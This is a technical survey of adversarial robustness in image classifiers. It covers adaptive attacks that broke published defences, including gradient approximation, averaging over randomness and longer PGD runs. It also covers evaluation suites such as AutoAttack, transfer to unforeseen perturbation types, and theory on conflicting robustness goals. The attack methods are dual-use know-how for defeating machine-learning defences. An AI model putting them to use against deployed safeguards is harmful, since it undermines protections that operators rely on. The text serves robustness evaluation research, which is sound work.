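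Combining PGD training with another defence could make a network less robust. A network with thermometer encoding and adversarial training had a claimed accuracy of 80%, but an adaptive attack reduced it to 30%, compared with 47% for PGD training alone. Its developers had needed a special attack to generate training examples through the encoding, and that attack was weak. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not make it more robust.

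### Building an attack around the defence

Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from three leading conferences, ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. Developers had tested most of them against adaptive attacks, although the case notes list three without such tests. All thirteen were weaker than claimed, and most were no better than an undefended model. Tramèr and colleagues used only existing attack techniques. Developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own defence.

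Designing an adaptive attack starts with choosing a loss that rises only when the attacker gets closer to the real goal. One of the thirteen defences, *Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, gives each class its own adversarially trained detector. A classifier names a class, and that class's detector accepts or rejects the image. To turn a cat into an accepted dog, the attacker has to make the classifier name "dog" and the dog detector accept the image. The developers' test first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest detector score among the wrong classes, so it might raise the frog detector's score while the classifier was naming "dog". Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one class at a time, pushed both the classifier and that class's detector towards it, and kept the best result over all targets. Their attack reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

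Next come gradients that are missing or useless. With ten-level thermometer encoding, a pixel value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising it to 0.67 changes nothing, so the derivative is zero, and as it passes 0.7 a digit flips and the derivative does not exist. Athalye and colleagues' remedy, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), runs the real encoding when it computes the output and substitutes a smooth ramp when it works backwards to the gradient. For a defence that cleans an image x with some function g before classifying it with f, the cleaned image is close to the original, so the attacker can treat g as if it did nothing:

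$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x}\;\approx\;\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)}.$$

The approximation is crude, but its errors tend to average out over many steps.

*k-Winners-Take-All* keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, which breaks the loss surface into tiny plateaus. The gradient on one plateau gives no information about the next. Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients from 20,000 random points around the image to recover the overall slope. This reduced accuracy from a claimed 13.1% to zero without adversarial training, and from 50.0% to 0.16% with it.

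An attacker facing a random defence should average the gradient over many random draws at every step, a technique known as Expectation over Transformation. *ME-Net* discards random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its developers restarted their attack many times but computed each gradient from a single draw, so every step responded to only one pattern of missing pixels. Averaging over 40 draws per step cut accuracy under attack from 35% to 15%. The accuracy of an adversarially trained version fell from 50% to 32%, which is lower than the 40% or more that the same architecture reaches with adversarial training alone.

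### A regularised ensemble, from 48% to 0%

An attack can have the right loss and usable gradients and still stop too early. *Ensemble Diversity* trains several networks together and adds two terms to their ordinary losses:

$$\sum_m L_{\mathrm{CE}}(f_m(x),y)\;-\;\alpha\,\mathcal H(f(x))\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{Vol}^2\big(\{f_m^{\setminus y}(x)\}\big).$$

Here f_m is the prediction of network m and f is the combined prediction. The entropy term H rewards uncertainty in f. The volume term is large when the networks spread their remaining probability differently over the wrong classes. These differences were meant to make the networks hard to fool with one perturbation.

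This objective doesn't obviously mask gradients, so Tramèr and colleagues expected standard attacks to work. The published results also looked odd. At a budget of 0.02, the ensemble beat a leading adversarially trained model by 30.4% to 27.8%, even though it hadn't trained on any attacks. An attack that started from the clean image also did better than an otherwise identical attack with a random start.

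The developers had allowed the attack ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. Ten steps from the clean image just reach the edge of the perturbation set if they all go in the right direction. From a random start, the worst point may be up to twice as far away, which probably explains the odd result. Tramèr and colleagues took the developers' code and model and gradually strengthened the attack, at a budget of 0.01, less than a third of the usual 8/255.

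| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None (as published) | 48.4% |
| Steps three times as long | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| Second attack added | 5% |
| Second attack repeated | 0% |

The second attack, by Brendel and colleagues, starts with a heavily distorted image that the model already misclassifies, then moves along the decision boundary towards the clean image. It succeeded on the images where PGD had stalled. More than half of the claimed robustness had depended only on step length and the number of steps, and the diversity terms gave no protection.

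### Signs that an attack is failing

Comparisons between attacks can reveal a weak test even when nobody knows what is wrong with it. Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs: a single gradient step beats many steps, random sampling finds harmful perturbations that a gradient search misses, or an attacker who cannot see inside the model does better than one who can. Thermometer encoding showed the last sign in its developers' own paper, where perturbations copied from another network cut accuracy to 67% while the supposedly stronger direct attack left it at 80%.

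The evaluator should also raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so with a budget of 0.5 an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, and no classifier can beat guessing, which is 10% accurate for ten equally common classes. A defence based on error-correcting codes still scored nearly 40% at that budget. Its implementation took logarithms in a numerically unstable way, which ruined the gradients, although its developers had cited the falling accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues removed that step, switched to a better-behaved loss, and cut accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from 57% to under 5%.

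The final score should count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. If two attacks each fool a different half of the test images, the model's robust accuracy is 0%, even though either attack alone would put it at 50%.

### AutoAttack's four attacks

Building a new attack for every defence takes time and skill, and developers have little incentive to break their own work. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, assembled AutoAttack as a minimum test that needs no tuning. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four of these:

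- **APGD with cross-entropy** is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, and it resumes from the best point so far.
- **APGD with a ratio loss** runs the same search towards each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn.
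- **FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, using a straight-line approximation of the decision boundary.
- **Square Attack** tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses the model's scores but no gradients, and stops after 5,000 queries.

The ratio loss guards against the trick behind defensive distillation. In its basic form it is

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{z_{\text{wrong}}-z_{\text{correct}}}{z_{\text{1st}}-z_{\text{3rd}}},$$

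where the numerator is the best wrong class's score minus the correct class's score, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 10 and the next two score 8 and 3, the loss is −2/7. Multiply all the scores by 100 and it is still −2/7, so a defence gains nothing by inflating them.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models. For 48 of them, the robust accuracy it measured was lower than the developers had reported. The difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight.

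### Adversarial training and penalties under the same test

Those results allow a comparison between adversarial training and penalties on sensitivity. All the figures are for CIFAR-10 at about 8/255.

| Defence | Clean | Claimed robust | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial training* | | | |
| PGD training with unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| PGD training, stopped early | 85.34% | 58% | 53.42% |
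| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.43% | 53.08% |
| PGD training | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| Single step with random start | 83.34% | 46.06% | 43.21% |
| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 60.6% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25% | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.82% | 66.9% | 26.93% |
| *Penalties* | | | |
| Linearity penalty | 86.28% | 52.81% | 52.84% |
| Curvature penalty (CURE), wide network | 83.11% | 41.4% | 38.50% |
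| Curvature penalty (CURE), ResNet-18 | 80.41% | 36.3% | 33.70% |
| Image-like gradients | 93.79% | 15.5% | 0.26% |

The claims for curvature and linearity penalties held up at least as well as those for standard adversarial training. The model trained with Qin and colleagues' linearity penalty was the only one whose score did not fall, because they had tested it with an unusually thorough attack. Its score was within a point of those for TRADES and early-stopped PGD training. Chan and colleagues' method of making gradients look like images, whose MNIST score had seemed too good, kept almost none of its reported accuracy, though Croce and Hein had to retrain that model. These results cover only three penalty methods. They do not include the ordinary Jacobian penalty, which did much worse than PGD training under AutoAttack in Le and colleagues' later comparison.

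The most exaggerated robustness claims came from the adversarial training group. For the bilateral model, APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 69.6%, which was higher than the developers had claimed. Switching to the ratio loss lowered accuracy to 36.6%, and targeting one wrong class after another lowered it to 29.7%. Training had made cross-entropy a poor guide to the model's weaknesses, and extra PGD steps on that loss, however many, probably would not have revealed the problem. A paper's statement that a model is "adversarially trained" is therefore weak evidence of robustness until someone attacks the model with a different objective.

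### What a standard suite misses

AutoAttack can overestimate a defence's robustness, and Croce and Hein do not present it as definitive. It reduced the accuracy of one adversarially trained version of *k-Winners-Take-All* to 18.5%, but a longer run of Square Attack reduced it to about 8%. The attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for this defence reduced another version's accuracy to 0.16%.

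Two versions of the same attack can differ greatly in strength. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) used a benchmark called AttackBench to compare 102 attacks on nine networks. For each network, AttackBench plots the lowest accuracy that any attack achieved at each budget. An attack's "optimality" measures how closely it follows that curve. APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another, and they trace such gaps to details such as the loss function and the number of restarts. Tramèr and colleagues found a similar mistake in one of the thirteen defences they examined. Its version of PGD left out the sign operation, so the attack hardly moved wherever the gradient was tiny.

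AttackBench can identify a poor implementation, but its reference curve is only as good as the best attack in the collection. If a defence makes every attack in the collection perform poorly, they can all still score well.

Dummy-class defences come close to doing this. They give each of the K real classes a dummy partner and train the network to assign perturbed images to the correct class's partner. If a dummy class scores highest, the system outputs the corresponding real class. Suppose a perturbed image of a cat scores 4 for "cat", 5 for "dummy cat" and 2 for "dog". An attack designed only to push "cat" out of first place has succeeded, but the system still outputs "cat".

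Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, changed the goal to match the way the system really answers. With y as the correct class and y+K as its partner, the attack succeeds only if

$$\max(z_y,\,z_{y+K})-\max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+K\}}z_i<0.$$

Their loss pushes down both scores and gives more weight to whichever is higher. On CIFAR-10, one such defence scored 58.61% under AutoAttack, 32.01% under 100 steps of the new attack, and 29.52% when Yu and colleagues ran 1,000 steps and also tried specific target classes. The defended model was a ResNet-18. Another ResNet-18, trained with the fast single-step method, scored 43.2% under AutoAttack. The dummy classes had seemed to offer high robustness along with 88.8% clean accuracy, but most of that advantage came from testing with AutoAttack.

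AutoAttack would have needed only a different objective, but somebody had to read the defence to see that. AutoAdvExBench, which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues released in 2025, tests whether AI agents can do this work by asking them to break published image defences. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that one agent broke 75% of the simplified, exercise-style defences but only 13% of those in real research code. A stronger language model broke 54% and 21%, respectively. Agents have since become much better at long programming tasks, so these early scores probably understate what they can do now.

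### Canaries and the weakest examples

Even a good attack yields an average over test images, which can hide very weak spots. To look for such spots, Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, plant mislabelled images, called canaries, in the training set. They choose training images that seem to lie near a decision boundary, replace each correct label with the most plausible wrong one, and train the model as usual. Then, for each canary whose wrong label the model has learned, they search for a small perturbation that brings back the correct label.

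When mislabelled canaries made up 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, a PGD-trained network learned 67.4% of their wrong labels. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the search reversed 91.10% of those learned labels, while an ordinary attack succeeded on 36.82% of the test images that the network had classified correctly. With half that budget, the search still reversed 61% of the learned labels. For a network trained with TRADES, the search reversed 64.29% at the full budget and the ordinary attack succeeded on 38.65%. The audit therefore revealed a difference between the two networks that was not visible in their robust accuracy, which was similar.

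The 91% applies only to canaries, not to ordinary images. A canary has a label that contradicts its content, so the network has to learn it as an exception, and a small perturbation may be enough to restore the right answer. Jung and Szyller's control experiment with TRADES supports this reading. When they picked images and wrong labels at random, the search still reversed 52% of the labels the network had learned, so relabelling alone seems to account for about half of the gap between canaries and ordinary images.

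They also audited two certified defences, which come with a proof that no change up to a stated size can alter the prediction for a given image. For one of them, randomised smoothing, the guaranteed l2 radius averaged 0.449 on ordinary images and 0.061 on canaries. None of their attacks reversed a canary within its guaranteed radius.

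## Attacks left out of training, from 2017

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues invited outsiders to attack their robust digit classifier by changing each pixel by at most 0.3, the same limit used in training. Other researchers soon attacked it without that limit. Their attacks show how far the network's protection extended beyond the perturbations used in training, but they do not test the original claim, which covered only changes within the limit.

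### The digit classifier under other norms

Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, used an attack that minimises a mixture of l1 and squared l2 size, so it tends to change few pixels by large amounts. They computed the perturbations on three undefended networks and then tried them on the robust Madry model. At one setting, 94.5% succeeded. Some pixels changed by almost the full range from black to white, but the changes to all pixels added up to only about 34 times that range. PGD also fooled the model when its budget was 0.8, but its changes added up to about 270 times the range and covered the digit in visible noise. Sharma and Chen call their attack's distortion minimal, though the images they print come from a weaker setting that succeeded 39.9% of the time.

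Training with a larger budget did not help. When they retrained the network with a budget of 0.4, its accuracy fell to 11.35% on both clean and attacked digits. Exactly 11.35% of the test digits are 1s, so the network had apparently learned to classify every digit as a 1.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, attacked the same classifier under three norms. The l0 "norm" is the number of pixels changed, regardless of how much each one changes. Under each norm, an image counts as correct only if every attack failed.

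| Model | l-infinity, 0.3 | l2, 1.5 | l0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Undefended, pixels rounded to black or white | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| PGD-trained at l-infinity 0.3 | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| One generative model per digit | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| The same, pixels rounded | 77% | 39% | 82% |

PGD training made the network more vulnerable to l0 attacks. Changing four pixels was enough to fool the trained network on a typical image, compared with nine for the undefended one. The thresholds in the trained network's first layer probably explain this, because they block only small changes to a pixel. An l2 budget of 1.5 changes each pixel by only about 0.05 if spread over all 784, but it can also change 25 pixels by 0.3 or turn two pixels from black to white. The second row of the table supports this explanation, since rounding the pixels gives much of the same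 l-infinity robustness without adversarial training.

The 35% accuracy under l2 attacks shows that robustness partly transferred, but earlier tests had suggested much more transfer. An l2 version of PGD left accuracy at 88%, while an attack that uses only the predicted labels instead of gradients cut it to 37%. Mądry and colleagues had reported that a typical l2 perturbation had to be longer than 5 to succeed, but Schott and colleagues found that 1.4 was enough. Training in one norm had masked the gradients that an attacker would follow in another.

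The generative models in the last two rows were not trained on attacks. They classify a digit by how well each class's model can reproduce it. They did well where PGD training did badly, but a preliminary version reached only 54% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### Rotations and shifts

Moving a digit three pixels to the left hardly affects how people read it, but the shift can turn black pixels white, which puts it far outside any small norm limit. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tried 775 combinations of rotations up to 30 degrees and shifts up to three pixels on each image. The table gives accuracy under the worst combination.

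| Network | Clean | Shifts only | Rotations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 89.8% | 71.0% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, l-infinity-trained | 98.7% | 34.1% | 72.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 66.2% | 24.7% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity-trained | 80.2% | 59.0% | 21.0% | 6.0% |

On MNIST, l-infinity training made the network much more vulnerable to shifts. On CIFAR-10 it made little difference, and the networks trained with and without it both kept a little over 70% of their clean accuracy under shifts and just over a quarter under rotations. When Engstrom and colleagues combined pixel changes with rotations and shifts, the total drop in accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate drops, as expected if the two weaknesses are separate.

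Attacks that rotate and shift an image needed a different search method. They have only three parameters, but 200 gradient steps left an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at 62.7% accuracy. Choosing the most damaging of ten random transformations cut it to 20.1%. Gradient steps get stuck because the loss has many low peaks along these parameters. Engstrom and colleagues therefore trained on the worst of ten random transformations of each image. On ImageNet, this raised accuracy under a grid search over rotations and shifts to 52.8%, compared with 31.4% for ordinary training and 32.9% for training on random rotations and shifts.

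Larger training sets have not removed the weakness. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, found that shifting an image by a single pixel substantially changes the internal representation of about 40% of test images in leading models. They propose a rule for choosing which crop of the image to classify, which cuts the success rate of one-pixel shifts to below 5% and lowers accuracy by about 1%. The rule works because they specified the transformation. The same limit applies to robustness that comes from a network's design. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) made networks resistant to shifts by averaging features over the whole image, but found no significant gain against rotation or scaling. One of the modified networks was less stable under rotation than the original.

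### Which training transfers to which attack

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) gives this situation a formal definition. Let S(x) be the set of perturbed inputs around x that the designer trains on, and T(x) the set available to the real attacker. The attacker is "unforeseen" if T contains everything in S and more. The worst loss over T is then at least as high as the worst loss over S:

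$$\max_{x'\in T(x)} L(\theta,x',y)\;\ge\;\max_{x'\in S(x)} L(\theta,x',y).$$

Low loss on S therefore guarantees nothing about the rest of T. Any protection there has to be measured.

The broadest early measurement is by Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. They trained 48 networks on 100 classes from ImageNet, each against one of eight attacks, and tested every network against all eight. Six of the attacks served as the unforeseen ones:

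- **l1** limits the sum of the pixel changes.
- **Elastic** warps the image smoothly.
- **JPEG** alters the frequency values that the JPEG format stores, not the pixels.
- **Fog** and **Snow** add simulated weather, with the pattern optimised to cause errors. The optimised snowflakes were fainter than random ones but did more damage.
- **Gabor** overlays a striped noise texture.

A warp of 2 and an l2 change of 2,400 are not comparable sizes, so a fair comparison across attacks needs a common scale. Kang and colleagues chose six sizes for each attack, from barely harmful to severe. At each size, they found the best accuracy that a standard network could reach when trained against that attack. A defence's score against an attack is its total accuracy over the six sizes, as a percentage of the total for these trained networks. For Elastic, the trained networks average 67%, so a defence that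 averages 33.5% scores 50. The overall score is the mean over the six unforeseen attacks.

The table shows networks trained against l-infinity or l2 attacks. Budgets are in brightness levels, from 0 to 255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | l-infinity score | l2 score | Mean of six unforeseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| l-infinity, 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
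| l-infinity, 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| l-infinity, 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| l-infinity, 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| l2, 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| l2, 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| l2, 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

Training against l-infinity changes of 4 levels tripled the network's score on attacks left out of training. As the training changes grew from 4 to 16 levels, the l-infinity score kept rising but the score on unforeseen attacks fell. A developer who tested only with l-infinity attacks would have missed this decline.

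Training against l2 attacks transferred better, and the gap widened at larger budgets. It improved the scores against every unforeseen attack except Fog, including warps, snow and striped noise, which have little in common with l2 changes. This may be because an l2 budget of 2,400 lets an attacker move all 150,528 values of an image by about 6 levels each, or move 88 of them from black to white, so training covers both faint, widespread changes and strong, concentrated ones. Even so, the mean score of 50.7 was far below the 80 to 90 or more that specialists reached against their own attacks. Adding l-infinity attacks to the l2 training raised the mean only to 50.9.

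Robustness to warps transferred worst to other attacks. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) reports that training against stronger warps improved accuracy against strong warps but lowered it against every other attack. In the larger study, increasing the warp limit from 2 to 8 raised the Elastic score from 68 to 91 and lowered the l-infinity score from 37 to 31. An undefended network has an l-infinity score of 7.3, so warp training still helped against l-infinity attacks, but training against stronger warps helped less.

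Testing at a single budget can hide such effects. An l2-trained network looked well defended against small warps, and only larger warps revealed the gap. Some methods that involve no attacks also helped. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits, raised a standard network's mean score from 13.2 to 23.2 with little loss of clean accuracy, but this was less than half of what l2 training achieved.

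### Architecture and pre-training

Kang and colleagues varied the attack but used one network design for all their adversarial training. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) instead varied the network and always trained with l-infinity perturbations of 4/255. It adapted 40 networks, already trained on large image collections, to each of six small datasets. The tests covered clean images, AutoAttack's l-infinity, l2 and l1 attacks, and 11 everyday corruptions such as blur, snow and compression.

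Accuracy depended heavily on the starting network. The best was ConvNeXt, a large convolutional network pre-trained in the ordinary way on labelled images and then adapted with the TRADES loss. Its accuracy averaged 66% over all datasets and tests, compared with 53% for the best small network. On two of the datasets, one of object photographs and one of satellite images, the best networks exceeded 80% on every test. These averages include clean images and the l-infinity attack used in training, so they overstate performance on perturbations not used in training.

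Networks pre-trained with adversarial training took the top three places when adaptation to a new task lasted only five passes through the data or changed only the final layer. After 50 passes with all layers adjustable, the best of them ranked ninth. Robustness from pre-training evidently carries over to a new task, but longer training on that task can make up for its absence.

The study also measured whether networks that rank high on one kind of perturbation rank high on the others. The average rank correlation was 0.80 across all 80 combinations of network and loss, 0.85 among large networks and 0.61 among small ones. Of the three design types, networks that mix convolution with transformer-style attention had the highest average correlation (0.87) and purely convolutional networks had the lowest (0.74), although a convolutional network ranked first overall.

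These correlations are weaker evidence of transfer than they look. They compare rankings, so they would stay high even if every network lost half its accuracy on unfamiliar attacks. Some of the agreement must also come from clean accuracy, since a network that recognises more aircraft in clean images has more correct answers to keep under any attack. The study also averages absolute values, so a strong negative correlation would count as agreement. The results do support the claim that a better starting network can raise accuracy on several kinds of perturbation at once, even if the designer hasn't specified them.

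### The budget

Even with the right norm, the designer has to guess how large the attacker's perturbations will be. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at five l-infinity budgets and tested each version at all five with 20-step PGD. The last two rows of the table show results for their proposed remedy, a "threat-conditional network".

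| Training budget | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.09% | 57.86% | 8.94% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 93.09% | 86.80% | 76.80% | 51.01% | 20.50% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 85.81% | 79.28% | 61.39% | 28.68% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 83.92% | 78.61% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 80.27% | 75.82% | 65.71% | 43.10% |
| Conditional, given the true budget | 93.85% | 87.46% | 80.49% | 66.36% | 45.16% |
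| Conditional, always given 8/255 | 87.44% | 83.73% | 79.58% | 69.80% | 45.16% |

Robustness fades gradually beyond the training budget. The network trained at 1/255 keeps 76.80% accuracy against attacks of 2/255, but only 20.50% at 8/255. Overestimating the attacker also lowers accuracy. The network trained at 8/255 has covered the smaller attacks, since every change within 1/255 is also within 8/255, but it loses 11 points of clean accuracy and does worse than the 1/255 network against attacks of 1/255.

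Hou and Liu try to avoid the choice by making the budget an input. A small added network turns the number ε into a scale Γ and a shift B for each channel of the main network's internal features F(x), and replaces those features with

$$(1+\Gamma(\varepsilon))\odot F(x)+B(\varepsilon),$$

where ⊙ multiplies each channel by its own scale. Training draws a budget at random for each update, with extra weight on clean images, and attacks the network within that budget. At larger budgets the learned scales shrink, which damps the features that an attacker could disturb. The addition makes the network 4.6% larger, and one set of weights takes the place of five separately trained models.

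The network needs the attack budget as an input at test time, and an attacker will not supply it. Hou and Liu acknowledge this and leave the detection of an unknown budget to later work. A wrong setting can sharply reduce accuracy, which was 11.68% against attacks of 8/255 when the input was set to zero. Always setting the input to 8/255 is safer and still beats ordinary training at 8/255 in every column, but clean accuracy then falls to 87.44%, which removes most of the promised gain on clean images. Oddly, against attacks of 4/255, the network did better with the wrong setting of 8/255 than with the right one.

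The choice of attack matters even more. When Hou and Liu ran AutoAttack at 8/255, the conditional network scored 25.28%, compared with 31.29% for ordinary training at that budget. With a larger network, the scores were 24.47% and 37.51%. These figures contradict their appendix, which says the conditional network matches or beats the best ordinary one at every budget and under every attack. The conditional network lost about 20 points between PGD and AutoAttack, while the ordinary ResNet-18 lost 12, so part of its advantage under PGD was probably due to a weak test. Under AutoAttack, it is still a reasonable compromise for small budgets, but not a replacement for a network trained specifically for 8/255.

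### Sets drawn too wide

A larger perturbation set can include changes that alter what the image shows, so it is not necessarily the more cautious choice. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied the resulting errors in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. In what they call an invariance-based example, the true label changes but the model's output stays the same, which is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. In one case, altering 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but robust models still classify it as a 3.

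To make such images automatically, they took a digit and found the closest training image of a different class, after small rotations and shifts to line the two up. They then copied over only the parts of the difference needed to change the digit. People labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. At the usual MNIST budget of 0.3 per pixel, 21% of the automatic images succeeded. At 0.4, 37% of the automatic images succeeded, as did 88% of those the researchers made by hand.

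The 0.4 budget matters because a certified defence from 2019 had guaranteed correct answers at that budget for 87% of test digits. Its proof was sound, but the guarantee holds only if the correct answer is the same for every image within the budget. On the new images, the network's answers matched people's in 60% of the automatic cases and 12% of the handmade ones, the latter being close to chance. More robust models matched people's answers less often, and even models trained for budgets below 0.1 did worse on these images than undefended models.

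Ordinary test scores don't reveal the problem, because clean digits of different classes are so far apart that a network can ignore very large changes and still classify the test set well. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same trade-off on harder image tasks once models become robust enough for it to appear. In a small human study by Bartoldson and colleagues, some perturbed CIFAR-10 images no longer matched their labels, which suggests that the trade-off has begun to appear at 8/255.

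Shrinking the budget does not solve the problem if the norm is a poor measure of how much a change alters an image's meaning. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' examples, an l2 change of length 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length leaves the goldfinch easy to recognise. An l2 limit below 19 excludes the noise, so a model may still fail on it, but training with a limit of 19 or more requires the model to call the pineapple a goldfinch. The small shifts that broke the digit classifier raise the same problem, because an l-infinity budget large enough to include them would also include changes from one digit to another.

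A better distance measure would always place images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as the classification task, because anyone who had it and one labelled example of each class could classify a new image perfectly by copying the label of the nearest example.

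## Training for attacks that are not fully specified, from 2019

No available distance measure fully captures how much a change alters an image's meaning, so designers have looked for ways to depend less on any single measure. The most direct way is to train against several perturbation sets at once.

### Training on several sets

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) tested two versions of this idea. Both run a separate attack for each set on every training image. The "max" strategy then trains only on the perturbed image with the highest loss, which prepares the network for an attacker who picks the most damaging set for each image. The "average" strategy trains on all the perturbed images and aims for a low average error across the sets. The computation for both strategies grows in proportion to the number of sets.

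In the table, an image counts as correct only if every attack on it fails. The second column gives the accuracy of the weakest specialist, a network trained and tested on only one of the sets. This is the best result to expect from a single network if the sets do not interfere with each other.

| Dataset and sets | Weakest specialist | Max | Average | Max, mixed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: l-infinity 0.3, l2 2, l1 10 | 71.8% | 52.4% | 49.9% | – |
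| MNIST: l-infinity 0.3, rotations and shifts | 91.4% | 83.8% | 82.9% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10: l-infinity 4/255, l1 2,000/255 | 66.2% | 61.1% | 59.4% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10: l-infinity 4/255, rotations and shifts | 71.0% | 65.7% | 65.2% | 56.0% |

Both strategies beat every specialist once all the attacks were allowed. On CIFAR-10, for example, the l-infinity specialist kept only 16.4% accuracy when the attacker could also use l1 changes. But the combined networks fell 5 to 22 points short of the weakest specialist's accuracy against its own attack. The last column shows results for mixed attacks, which split the budget between two types of change, using perhaps half the permitted rotation and half the permitted pixel change. Mixing two norms added little, but mixing pixel changes with rotations did much more damage, so specifying both sets of changes in advance does not cover their combinations.

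The poor result for three norms on MNIST was partly due to gradient masking. Like Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier, the network had learned thresholds that flatten the gradients l1 and l2 attacks follow. Under l2 attacks, the "max" network's accuracy was 75.7% with PGD but 59.7% with an attack that used no gradients. Multi-step training can evidently mask gradients when it covers several norms at once.

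### When two kinds of robustness conflict

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that, in a simple artificial task, any classifier that resists one of two perturbation types is vulnerable to the other. They reused a dataset from Tsipras and colleagues in which the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its one reliable feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of its d weak features is normally distributed with mean yη and variance 1, where η is proportional to 1/√d.

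With 400 weak features, η = 0.1 and p = 97.7%, each type of attack is easy to resist separately. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature is right 97.7% of the time, even if an attacker changes every feature by 0.2, because that cannot turn +1 into −1. A classifier that adds up the weak features is also right 97.7% of the time on clean data. Its accuracy falls only to about 97.1% under an l1 attack with a budget of 2, because the attack can lower a typical total of 40 only to 38.

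The theorem concerns an attacker who can use either an l-infinity budget of 2η or an l1 budget of 2. It shows that every classifier's error, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 50%, so no classifier does better than one that always gives the same answer.

The proof compares two attacked inputs. For an input labelled +1, the l-infinity attack lowers each weak feature by 2η, so the weak features follow the distribution for −1 while the reliable feature still follows the distribution for +1. For an input labelled −1, the l1 attack reverses the reliable feature and leaves the weak ones alone. The two attacked inputs have the same distribution but different correct labels. Any answer a classifier gives is therefore right in one case and wrong in the other, so its accuracies under these two attacks add up to 100%.

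This argument requires each budget to be large enough to reverse one group of features completely, and it requires that no other features exist. Tramèr and Boneh show what can happen at different budgets. With at least 200 weak features and η = 2/√d, they reduce the l-infinity budget to 1.5η and raise the l1 budget to 3. A non-linear classifier can then do better than chance against both:

$$f(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(3\operatorname{sign}(x_0)+\frac{2}{\sqrt d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}x_i\Big).$$

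Only the sign of the reliable feature x₀ counts, so an attacker gains nothing by pushing x₀ further once its sign has changed, and using the rest of the l1 budget on the weak features has little effect. Tramèr and Boneh put the error at no more than 35%. Their proof slightly underestimates the attacker by assuming that reversing the sign takes a change of 2, when just over 1 is enough. Correcting this raises the error to about 37% for 200 weak features, still well below 50%.

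A mixed attack defeats even this classifier. The attacker uses two thirds of the l-infinity budget to lower each weak feature's mean from η to 0, and one third of the l1 budget to move the reliable feature from 1 to 0. No information about the label remains, so no classifier can do better than chance.

They also prove that robustness to l-infinity changes conflicts almost completely with robustness to a simplified form of rotations and shifts, which can move the reliable feature to any of N positions. With 49 positions, a separate classifier for each attack can keep its error below 10%, but any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5% across the two attacks.

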